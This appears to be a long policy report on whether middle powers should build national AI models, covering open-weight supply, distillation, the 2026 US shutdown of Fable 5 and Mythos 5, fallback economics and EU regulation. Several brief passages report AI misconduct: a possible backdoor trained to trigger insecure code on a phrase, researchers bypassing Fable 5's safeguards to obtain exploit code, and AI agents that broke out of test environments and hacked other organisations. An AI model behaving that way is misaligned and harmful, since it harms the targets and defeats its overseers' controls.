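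*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay that makes the case for national models, argues that governments can't count on a steady supply of open weights. Frontier models cost billions to develop, and a company that gives one away will struggle to recover the money. Alibaba kept the weights of its two latest Qwen models private. Meta did the same with Muse Spark, partly because the model had triggered the company's internal safety thresholds. American companies that do publish weights also have a reason to hold back models that would compete with their paid products.

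In a report on Chinese models published with the House Select Committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes open-weight releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. It finds that the strategy's money-making stage has begun.

So far, other developers have filled the gaps. Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral and Amazon all released large open-weight models in the second half of 2026. Investors have also been willing to back a follower. Z.ai's shares rose more than 2,000% between its listing in January and late June, according to the business news site KrASIA, as GLM-5.2 attracted attention. A high share price makes it easier to raise money for the next model, though it doesn't mean the company is profitable. Leicht is more doubtful that a second-best developer can sustain a business, and points out that xAI has resorted to renting its computing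 to Anthropic.

If all open releases stopped, governments would keep the models they had already downloaded. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the frontier in early December 2026, so after a year without new releases it would be about 15 months behind. Further post-training could recover some of that gap. A government would have time to start its own programme, but it would start late, with an inexperienced team. It could reduce this risk by paying a small team to adapt open models in the meantime.

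### Security concerns about Chinese models

In a November 2026 report, the House committees compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash have not paid a Chinese developer, but their use of Chinese models suggests that a customer can become dependent without paying. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers, where they help to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months.

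The comparison with Huawei only partly fits. A downloaded model can run on a closed network, with no contact with its maker. The committees accept that running models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. A government elsewhere could get the same protection by running them on its own servers.

A model that runs on local servers can still be untrustworthy. Its developer could train it to act normally until it meets a particular phrase or situation, and then to write insecure code or give misleading advice. *Against Comparative Advantage* calls such tampering an unsolved research problem. The House report warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. A ministry might accept that risk in a model that summarises public consultations, but not in one that writes software for the electricity grid.

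A government could also avoid Chinese models. On Raschka's measure, using Ergo instead of Kimi K3.1 Pro would put it about three months further behind, which matters little for routine administration. The House committees would welcome that choice, since their first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. But a middle power would then rely on American companies, instead of Chinese ones, to keep publishing their models. Mistral's models are the obvious choice for European governments that want to avoid relying on either.

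### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The House report concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

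Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to learn from American models. A US official said the US government considers this the main reason the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese officials have defended distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, as a standard technique.

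The answer matters even to governments that have never distilled a model. If the US official is right and American companies find a way to stop distillation, the open-weight models those governments adapt will fall further behind. If distillation is only one factor, followers will still have published methods, better chips and knowledge of what works.

American companies are already trying to block distillation. *Against Comparative Advantage* reports that Anthropic has cracked down on educational accounts and introduced stricter checks for research organisations and startups. Blocking distillation completely would be hard, because a distiller's requests can look like an ordinary customer's. Stricter checks could also exclude legitimate users in middle powers.

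A publicly funded developer would have trouble using the technique on the best models anyway. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors, and a ministry could hardly fund a developer that broke those terms. The developer could legally and cheaply distil from an open-weight model whose licence allows it, such as GLM-5.2, but the new model would then be following one that is itself behind the frontier.

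### Leicht's dilemma

Even a cheap follower model is a waste of money if nobody needs it. Leicht argues against cut-down national models because a follower would be too weak if the United States withheld its best models, and importing would be cheaper if it didn't. He accepts that fast followers would be enough if the very best models mattered less than he fears.

The first half of the dilemma is most convincing where countries or companies compete directly. A good model is little reassurance to a bank whose attackers have the best one available. *Against Comparative Advantage* agrees that middle powers need access to frontier models for national security and for markets where a small lead compounds quickly.

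Many other tasks have a fixed standard. A model that can answer a guest's question about a booking stays useful when a better model appears, and Airbnb's use of Qwen suggests that followers already meet the standard for such work. A follower's model can even help in security. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. But one successful defence doesn't show that such a model would be enough against a determined attacker with a frontier model.

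The second half of the dilemma is right about training from scratch but less convincing about adapting an existing model. AISI paired open-weight models with closed ones and compared their costs on tasks that both models solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer closed models may cost less than the two Claude models, as Luna's price suggests, so open-weight models won't always be cheaper. But a government that adapts an existing model pays almost none of the development cost, so it needs only a modest saving to recover what it spends.

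Access is also often partial, which the dilemma ignores by treating it as either open or closed. *Against Comparative Advantage* mentions Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which give selected organisations access to models with advanced cybersecurity skills. It also cites reports that the US Treasury secretary told Japan's government that selected Japanese banks would get access to Anthropic's Mythos. Suppliers could also restrict speed or volume of use. Chinese developers have begun to impose their own limits. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's public release by about two weeks for security checks and at first reserved its most sensitive functions for selected partners and verified users.

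Under partial restrictions, a country can keep importing models for most work and needs a substitute only for what it can't get. But suppliers are most likely to restrict access to skills such as attacking software, where GLM-5.3 was far behind Mythos 5. A temporary cut-off is easier to handle, since a follower only has to keep essential services running until it regains access to the better model.

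An open-weight model that a government has downloaded and tested could do that job too, for millions or tens of millions of dollars. To justify spending hundreds of millions a year on its own model some months behind the frontier, a government would have to distrust every available base model for some important use, or expect developers to stop publishing new ones.

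## Losing access to foreign models and the value of a fallback

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

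Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying system. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. It offered Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend software against attack.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order setting up voluntary government vetting of the most advanced models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
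| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | The government lets approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

The government cited national security, but Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic tested weaker models, including its Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities.

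Anthropic has an interest in downplaying the danger, and the government has not published its letter. Tech Policy Press mentions another possible motive, a fear that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that account comes from a single source.

Anthropic's other models stayed available and the order did not affect other companies' models, so most customers could switch to a slightly weaker model the same evening. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses already using the new models in their work had to stop mid-task, and that customers who reached the models through large cloud companies also lost access. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. But the direct damage was probably small, since a hospital could hardly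 have come to depend on a model that was three days old. The United States alarmed other governments by acting without warning and, at first, without exceptions for its allies.

### What allied governments said

Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told a technology conference in Paris the following week that "rules can change overnight", and that sovereignty meant still being able to act when they did. *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech* (Davies, 2026) reports that the French economy minister, Roland Lescure, joined the call for Europe to move quickly. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that others might switch off. In Britain, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, treated access to capable models as a defence issue.

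The European Commission was more cautious. Its spokesperson said that the Commission was assessing the practical consequences and that any contingency measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Chen's *The Anthropic Off-Switch Reached Brussels This Week*.

The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called for France and Europe to build their own capacity for frontier research. Its note, *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), lists earlier cases in which American policy cut people off from ordinary software. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after a US executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services because of US sanctions. Yet the council considers a large or lasting cut-off of such services unlikely. These cases are also weak evidence of how the United States would treat allies such as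 Germany or Japan.

### Managed access

The US attached conditions when it lifted the controls. Anthropic promised to watch for security problems, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The technology site Noqta (2026) reports that the commerce secretary warned in a letter that the controls could return if "circumstances change".

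Developers were already restricting their strongest models before June. Under managed access, a company decides which organisations may use a model and what they may do with it. Besides the cybersecurity schemes Glasswing and Daybreak, *Against Comparative Advantage* mentions GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's model for the life sciences. The essay compares managed access to the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's access depends on how closely it is aligned with the United States and how much it has invested.

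Since June the US government has had more say in who gets access to new American AI models. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported on 26 June that those partners would all be in the United States. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials were choosing which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases.

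By October the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This makes it hard for allies to plan for its effects.

Models that trail the leaders are weakest in the skills that companies withhold, so a national fallback is mainly useful if a country suddenly loses access to models it already relies on.

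### A fallback as insurance

A government that builds a model for this purpose is buying insurance. It pays every year for something that it hopes never to need. On average the purchase is worthwhile if

p × s × L > C − V

Here p is the chance that a cut-off begins in a given year, L is the loss it would cause without a fallback, and s is the share of that loss the fallback would prevent. C is the yearly cost of the fallback, and V is the yearly value of the model's other benefits, such as better service in the national language.

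Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model costs $1 billion a year and is useful only as a fallback. A cut-off would cost the country $20 billion, and the fallback would prevent half of that loss. The model would then save $10 billion in a cut-off, so it would break even if the chance of one were 10% a year.

If the $20 billion is the loss from a year-long cut-off, and the loss is the same every day, the break-even chance depends on the length of the cut-off as follows.

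| Length of cut-off | Loss without a fallback | Break-even chance if s is 0.5 | Break-even chance if s is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | $1 billion | Never pays | Never pays |
| 3 months | $5 billion | 40% a year | Never pays |
| 1 year | $20 billion | 10% a year | 50% a year |
| 2 years | $40 billion | 5% a year | 25% a year |

Another cut-off like the one in June 2026 would not justify the programme. Even if one happened every year, the fallback would save about $500 million a year and cost $1 billion a year. The table also overstates the loss from such a cut-off, because it assumes that users lose everything they rely on, when in June they lost only the newest two models.

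The losses from a real cut-off would change over time. The first days would probably be the most disruptive, before staff found other ways to work. In a long cut-off, a different kind of loss would grow as competitors abroad used better models each month. The fallback would also become less useful. A model that prevented half the loss in the first month might prevent a quarter of it after a year, unless a team was still improving it. The possibility of a long cut-off is therefore a stronger reason to pay for a working team than for any particular model.

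The other assumptions matter just as much. A loss of $20 billion is about 0.4% of a $5 trillion economy, roughly the size of Germany's. A country with a tenth of Germany's output might lose $2 billion, but it would have to spend just as much as Germany to build a model of the same quality, so its break-even chance would be 100% a year. If the model earned or saved Germany $600 million a year in normal times, Germany's break-even chance would fall from 10% to 4%.

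V can also be negative. In *Import Imperatives*, an essay arguing that middle powers should secure imports of frontier AI instead of building it, Leicht warns that governments tend to protect a national champion by making their own institutions use it. He complains that French civil servants start meetings by struggling with a domestic substitute for Zoom, then give up and phone each other. If agencies have to use a weaker model every day to keep it available for emergencies, the calculation should include the lost productivity.

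The formula treats a certain loss of $1 billion as equal to a 10% chance of losing $10 billion. Governments don't have to accept that. People insure their houses even though insurers make a profit, and a state could reasonably pay extra to keep hospitals or air defences running. That would justify a break-even chance somewhat below 10% in the example, but it wouldn't justify a fallback that isn't worth its cost at any chance of losing access.

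### How likely is a serious cut-off?

The evidence from June concerns the risk of a short cut-off that affects a few new models. Woodward and Rogoyski expect more of these, because governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works. The legal authority is still in place, and the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) argues that American flagship models will remain vulnerable to sudden suspension until Congress acts.

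A months-long cut-off of all American models would be a much bigger step, and no ally has suffered one in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT. That record is too short to show that the risk is low. If the chance were 10% a year, four years would still pass without a cut-off about two times in three.

The chance of losing access is probably lower for a close ally. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, and Leicht calls a full cut-off a nuclear option because it would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. The think tank CEPA argues that even the short ban damaged America's standing as a reliable supplier and made open models more attractive. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI.

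The June order went ahead despite these drawbacks. The chance of losing access also differs between countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration published rules that gave 18 close allies preferential access to advanced chips and limited access for most other countries, including some that considered themselves allies. The Trump administration withdrew the rules in May 2025, before their main provisions took effect. Countries outside that group of 18 have more reason to worry than members such as Britain and Japan.

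Woodward and Rogoyski compare relying on foreign AI models to relying on foreign satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny others access to GPS in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. The comparison explains why governments might insure against something unlikely. It is less useful for deciding whether they should build AI models, because a navigation satellite does the same job for many years, while a model must be replaced within months to keep up.

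Countries could also lose access to foreign models without any action by the US government. A heavily indebted supplier could fail, China could restrict its own companies' models, and companies sometimes hold products back because of local law.

### Cheaper insurance

The loss L in the formula depends on what users could still do without their usual model. When a government estimates the value of a national model, it should therefore count only the losses that cheaper precautions would not prevent.

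The simplest precaution is to use several suppliers. Leicht recommends that governments own the software that connects models to their files and procedures, so that they can replace one model with another. An agency that had done this in June could have moved from Fable 5 to GPT-5.5 with little trouble. But using two American suppliers doesn't protect against an order that covers all American companies, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to choose suppliers from different producing countries where possible and to add an open-weight model. Similarly, in a presidential memorandum of June 2026, the United States told its own national-security bodies to draw on diverse suppliers and keep control of the systems they run.

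Guaranteed import deals are Leicht's preferred option. A government would negotiate a long-term agreement with the major developers, covering its own use and setting minimum terms for private companies. He divides the risks that such deals have to cover into three levels:

- **Rising prices or worse service.** The remedy is to avoid being locked in to one supplier.
- **Rationing**, in which suppliers divert scarce computing power to other customers or to their own training. Nobody can stockpile AI capability, so the remedy is to arrange for inference in several countries, including some at home.
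- **A complete cut-off.** Secure domestic data centres can protect the most sensitive work, and a fast follower in a friendly country can serve as a fallback.

Leicht thinks the US–UK Tech Prosperity Deal came closest to the kind of import deal he has in mind, but it has stalled. No import deal can fully guarantee access, however well it is drafted. Anthropic withdrew its models in June because of a US government order, so a contract with the company could not have kept them running. Only the US government could promise not to issue such an order. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest asking it for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies. Even a signed promise would be hard to enforce in a crisis, but it would make a careless order like June's less likely.

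Countries may have to make concessions to get such promises. The United Arab Emirates got its agreement on American AI infrastructure partly by accepting limits on its cooperation with China.

A government can also try to host a foreign company's closed model on its own territory, but this secures access only if the government controls both the machines and a copy of the model's weights. The French AI and Digital Council points out that running an American service in a French data centre would not stop the supplier from shutting it down. A copy of the weights on a closed government network would keep working, though without updates. Few suppliers are likely to hand over the weights of their best model on those terms, because a stolen copy would be extremely valuable. They might do so for an older model, or for a few defence systems.

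That leaves open-weight models, which a government can download without anybody's agreement. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the government should store the weights itself, since the United States has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open models, and a download site can go offline as quickly as an API. The government also needs enough chips to run the models. Moonshot recommends at least 64 for each installation of Kimi K3. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer could run about 375 installations if it did nothing else, which might be enough for ministries and hospitals but not for the whole economy. A domestic model of the same size would need just as many chips.

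Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic machines for running open-weight or licensed models would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language or field would cost less than $10 million, and staff to test and operate these systems would cost tens of millions a year. They also want critical services to practice switching to the stored model regularly, so that the next loss of access to a foreign model makes those services worse but doesn't stop them.

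How much of the loss a fallback would prevent depends on the work. Sorting security alerts, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first do not need a frontier model, but more demanding security work might. In a joint British and American test, Kimi K3 failed to achieve the most serious kind of break-in using any of 41 software flaws, while the best closed models managed it with about 20. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results.

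Cheap precautions greatly weaken the case for a national model as a fallback. Suppose, again only for illustration, that stored open-weight models and the chips to run them cost $200 million a year and would prevent 40% of a $20 billion loss from a cut-off. They would pay for themselves if the chance of a cut-off was 2.5% a year. Adding a national model for another $1 billion a year might raise the share prevented to 50%. That would save only an extra $2 billion, so the model would break even only if the chance of a cut-off was 50% a year.

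The best reply is that some uses can't rely on a downloaded model at all. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that middle powers most need strong AI in fields such as national security, where trusting Chinese models is riskiest. If a defence ministry refuses to run Kimi K3 and finds the American and French alternatives too weak, stored weights won't reduce its losses when it is cut off from foreign models, though a national model might prevent a large share of them. This supports building a model for a limited set of sensitive tasks, but not counting the whole economy's losses as a benefit of building one.

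The shared fallback that Leicht suggests would lower each country's cost. If European allies jointly kept a developer such as Mistral in business, ten countries could fund the same $1 billion programme by paying $100 million each. For a country that stood to lose $20 billion, the national model in the last example would then break even at a 5% chance of a cut-off, provided that all ten countries could use the model at once.

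### A fallback as bargaining power

So far the calculation includes no benefit from a fallback in a year without a cut-off, except through V. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that a fallback would be useful every year, because a country with a better alternative can get better terms from American suppliers.

As in any negotiation, a better fallback lowers the most a country should pay. Suppose access to the best foreign models is worth $10 billion a year to a country, and the best alternative, a free open-weight model, is worth $6 billion. The country should be willing to pay up to $4 billion for the foreign models. If it had a national model worth $7 billion, it would pay no more than $3 billion. That could save it up to $1 billion a year, enough to cover the cost of the model in the earlier example even if access were never cut off.

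A national model worse than the free open-weight model would save the country nothing. If it were worth $5 billion, the country would still use the open-weight model as its alternative, and suppliers could still charge $4 billion. To save money, the national model has to beat the alternatives that everyone already has, which is much harder than building a model that works.

Even a good fallback would probably save less than $1 billion, because suppliers compete and so can't charge the maximum. The price of a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year without any contribution from national models.

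The argument is more persuasive about political terms. A government that threatens a cut-off can demand concessions on trade or defence, but the size of the threatened loss limits what it can ask for. In the earlier example, a fallback that prevents half the damage reduces that loss from $20 billion to $10 billion, while one that prevents a tenth leaves it at $18 billion. A strong fallback also gives the foreign government less reason to make the threat, because the threat would achieve less, so it could lower p as well as the damage.

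Whether a fallback deters a cut-off depends on why the cut-off happens. A fallback might discourage a government that wants concessions, but the June order seems to have come from a security scare, and it also hit American users. A German or Japanese model would not have prevented it. Such a model would sway American negotiators only if they believed that German or Japanese ministries and companies would really switch to it. That is easier to believe if some of them already use the model for important work.

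## How regulation changes the case for a home-built model

A company can cut off access to an AI product as well as a government can. Most of the AI suppliers that EU law regulates are American, and any of them could respond to an unwelcome rule by keeping a product out of Europe. One argument for a European model is therefore that the EU needs it to enforce its own law:

1. EU law binds a foreign supplier only if the supplier wants to sell in the EU.
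2. A supplier that dislikes a rule can delay or withhold its product instead of complying.
3. If Europeans have no good substitute, regulators come under pressure to soften the rule.
4. A good European model would be a substitute, so suppliers would gain less by withholding theirs.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) comes close to this position. It accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American companies behave, but describes regulation without independent capability as "dependence management".

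### How much suppliers want the European market

The EU has about 450 million people, and the leading American developers have mostly accepted its rules. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness*. *What Sovereign AI Budgets Actually Buy* (Christoph, 2026) compares the EU's control over access to its market to Taiwan's position in advanced chipmaking, because in both cases others would lose too much by walking away.

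Signing a code is easier than following every rule. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* checked whether developers had published the training-data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. It found that OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to punish such failures. It can investigate a developer, restrict the sale of a model and impose fines of up to 3% of annual revenue. Anthropic's revenue was about $12 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion. If the EU provided 15% of revenue (an assumption, since the true share isn't public), that would equal about ten weeks of European revenue. A company would hardly leave the EU market over a fine of that size, especially since its customers would go to its rivals.

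The threat of regulation is much weaker against a developer with no business in Europe. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours, but anyone could still download the model's weights. A European model wouldn't solve this problem, because regulators would still struggle to enforce their rules against the foreign developer.

### Products that companies have withheld

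The most systematic evidence comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these models in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the US release. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases across the two markets mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the biggest obstacle, particularly the rules on training with personal data.

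Most of these delays didn't keep Europe from using the best model available. The exception was Claude 3 Opus, which reached EU users of Anthropic's web app 71 days late while it was the top-ranked model, but European developers could use it through the API from the first day. GovAI also found that delays became less common over time, with none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that US national security policy, which led to the June export controls, may now be the bigger barrier to access.

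GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a model, but its data end before the Commission could fine anyone, so they can't show how developers will react to enforcement.

Other cases involve products built on models. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* and Stan's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026) describe several of the best known.

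| Product | Reason for the delay | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's chatbot in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | Regulation | Reached the EU 18 months after the US |
| Google's AI Overviews in search | Regulation | Reached eight EU countries, nine months after the US |
| Meta's Llama 4 models | Unpredictable regulation | Meta left Europe out of the 2025 release |
| Apple Intelligence | Uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act | Reached the EU in spring 2025, about five months late |
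| Siri AI on iPhones and iPads | Digital Markets Act | Still unavailable in October 2026 |

A researcher interviewed by Fortune (2025) thought that companies explaining delays this way mainly feared fines, but might also be making a political point about overregulation.

Withholding a product costs some companies much less than others. Apple still sells iPhones in Europe without Siri AI, and Meta still sells advertising there without Llama 4. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to models, so they lose revenue from the first day they withhold one. This may be why Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate in GovAI's data. The second step of the argument therefore applies better to companies for which AI is an extra feature than to the suppliers that governments depend on most.

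### The dispute over Siri AI

The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to give rivals access to their systems on equal terms. Apple must therefore let other companies' assistants do what Siri can do on an iPhone. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) claims that this would let any assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without adequate protection. The company proposed an intermediary program to give rivals safer access, and wanted to launch Siri AI while it introduced the program over 18 months.

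The Commission refused. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called EU law "non-negotiable". He said that nothing in the law prevented the launch and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). During that time, no rival assistant would have had an equal chance of attracting iPhone users.

Apple still planned to offer Siri AI in Europe on Macs and its Vision Pro headset. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that the Digital Markets Act's access duties don't cover those systems. Europe's data protection law and the AI Act apply on Macs too, so neither seems to be keeping Siri AI off the iPhone.

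Apple may be using the delay to put pressure on the Commission. *Apple znów każe nam czekać* (Marteklas, 2026) reports Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman's view that Apple hopes frustrated customers will demand looser rules. Gurman expected Siri AI to reach the EU in spring 2027 at the earliest. The argument for a European model predicts this kind of pressure.

A European foundation model would do little to relieve it, though. Siri AI already runs on a model from another company, Google. Apple controls access to the iPhone's messages, apps and settings, which a better model from Mistral wouldn't provide. Mistral would instead benefit if the Commission held firm and made Apple open the iPhone to Mistral's assistant.

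### Has the Commission given way?

So far the Commission has enforced the Digital Markets Act even though there is no European substitute for Siri AI. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the dispute with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June 2026, but Siri AI stayed blocked. In July the Commission decided how Google must open Android to competing AI assistants by 2027, as Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* describes.

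The European Commission may also soon use its new powers under the AI Act. Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies' AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' answers to its questions.

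The case might fail for reasons unrelated to bargaining power. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that the AI Act exempts research and that lawyers doubt it covers incidents during testing. The Commission could respond that the companies had failed to assess the risks of their research. A European rival to Claude would not affect that legal question.

European politicians have been more willing to change the law than officials have been to grant exemptions. In July 2026 the European Parliament was considering the Digital Omnibus, a package that would make data rules easier for AI developers to follow (Markeviciute 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). Delayed products may have contributed to the proposal, but European companies also complain about the rules, so it isn't clear evidence that foreign suppliers forced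 the EU to retreat.

### When a European model would strengthen enforcement

Whether a European model gives regulators more bargaining power depends on which other suppliers would stay in the market. In the earlier negotiation example, the best foreign models were worth $10 billion a year to a country, a free open-weight model $6 billion and a national model $7 billion. Suppose one American company leaves and another stays with a model worth $9.5 billion. The country loses $0.5 billion a year, with or without a national model. If every American supplier leaves, the national model reduces the annual loss from $4 billion to $3 billion.

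So the argument applies only to disputes in which most foreign suppliers act together. They might do so if a rule were too burdensome for any of them to accept, or if the US government told them all not to comply. This is less likely when a regulator investigates one or two companies, because their competitors would gladly take their customers. Contracts with several suppliers are a cheap precaution against a cut-off and work here too, though Christoph warns that the buyer must have tested switching between them.

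A national developer can also weaken enforcement, because a government that has invested in a company has a reason to treat it leniently and to soften rules it dislikes. During the negotiations over the AI Act in late 2023, France, where Mistral is based, joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation of foundation models.

### What the rules cost a European developer

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. The developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

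The duties are heavier for models that could cause harm on a large scale. The Act as adopted presumes that a model poses such a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The exemptions for open-source models do not cover models in this category.

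At the rates assumed earlier, reaching the limit of 10^25 operations would cost only about $19 million. Any serious attempt to match the leaders would exceed it, since GPT-5 took over six times as much computing. Kimi K2.5 took a little over half the limit, so a country that efficiently trained a model close behind the leaders might avoid the heaviest duties, although the Commission can also designate smaller models for them.

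Developers don't publish what compliance costs them, so any estimate of its share of development cost is a guess. Thirty specialists at $300,000 each, plus $6 million for outside tests and computing, would cost $15 million a year. That is under 1% of the $1.9 billion R&D compute budget in the earlier example, but nearly 11% of the $141 million that MiniMax spent in a year. The share of a developer's whole budget would be lower, since it has other costs too. Compliance work doesn't shrink in proportion to the company, so the rules are probably a bigger burden for Mistral than for Google.

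Adapting an existing model is easier than building one, legally as well as technically. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the changes use more than a third of the original training compute. The earlier example of continued training used 1% of the original compute.

Data protection rules may burden European developers more than the AI Act does. An American company can launch at home, earn revenue and deal with European rules later, as Meta did with its chatbot. A European developer whose main customers are European governments can't wait 18 months, because its model would be out of date. In 2024 DW quoted a critic who predicted that regulation would stifle local developers while the big American companies eventually entered the EU market. GovAI found that delays have become rarer, which fits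 the prediction about American companies.

### Customers that the law creates

Regulation can also bring customers to European developers. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would change how public bodies buy cloud services and AI. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) reports that EU-based companies had about 29% of the European cloud market in 2017 and have lost market share since. Under the act, member states would assess how much their services depend on foreign suppliers, and a common framework would help public bodies use their buying power.

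Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes the Commission's proposal, which has four levels of assurance for cloud sovereignty and a principle of "open source first". The proposal also includes a preference margin, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission submitted proposal for a Regulation establishing a framework of measures*. With a margin of 10%, for instance, a qualifying bid could win even if it cost up to 10% more than its rival. The Parliament and member states still have to agree on the law and could change any of these provisions.

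Rules about clouds don't necessarily create demand for European models, because a French cloud company could run Chinese models such as Qwen or GLM on French machines. If "open source first" covers models whose developers publish only the weights, it might favour Chinese developers, which make the strongest models of this kind.

The same is true of many regulated industries. The Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires European banks to plan how they would leave a supplier of critical technology, and a second foreign supplier could satisfy that requirement. Hospitals have to protect patients' records, which they can do by running an open-weight model on their own servers or by using a dedicated copy of a closed model. *From Values to Benchmarks*, a 2026 study of models for Dutch government use, tested OpenAI's and Mistral's commercial models on dedicated copies.

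Armed forces have a better case for insisting on a European supplier, because they may need to know which company trained the model and which government can give that company orders. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* (2026) notes that Germany's armed forces decided not to use the American company Palantir for a military cloud and AI project and were examining European alternatives. Brookings sees similar demand in power grids, ports and telecommunications, where buyers may reject a Chinese system whatever its price.

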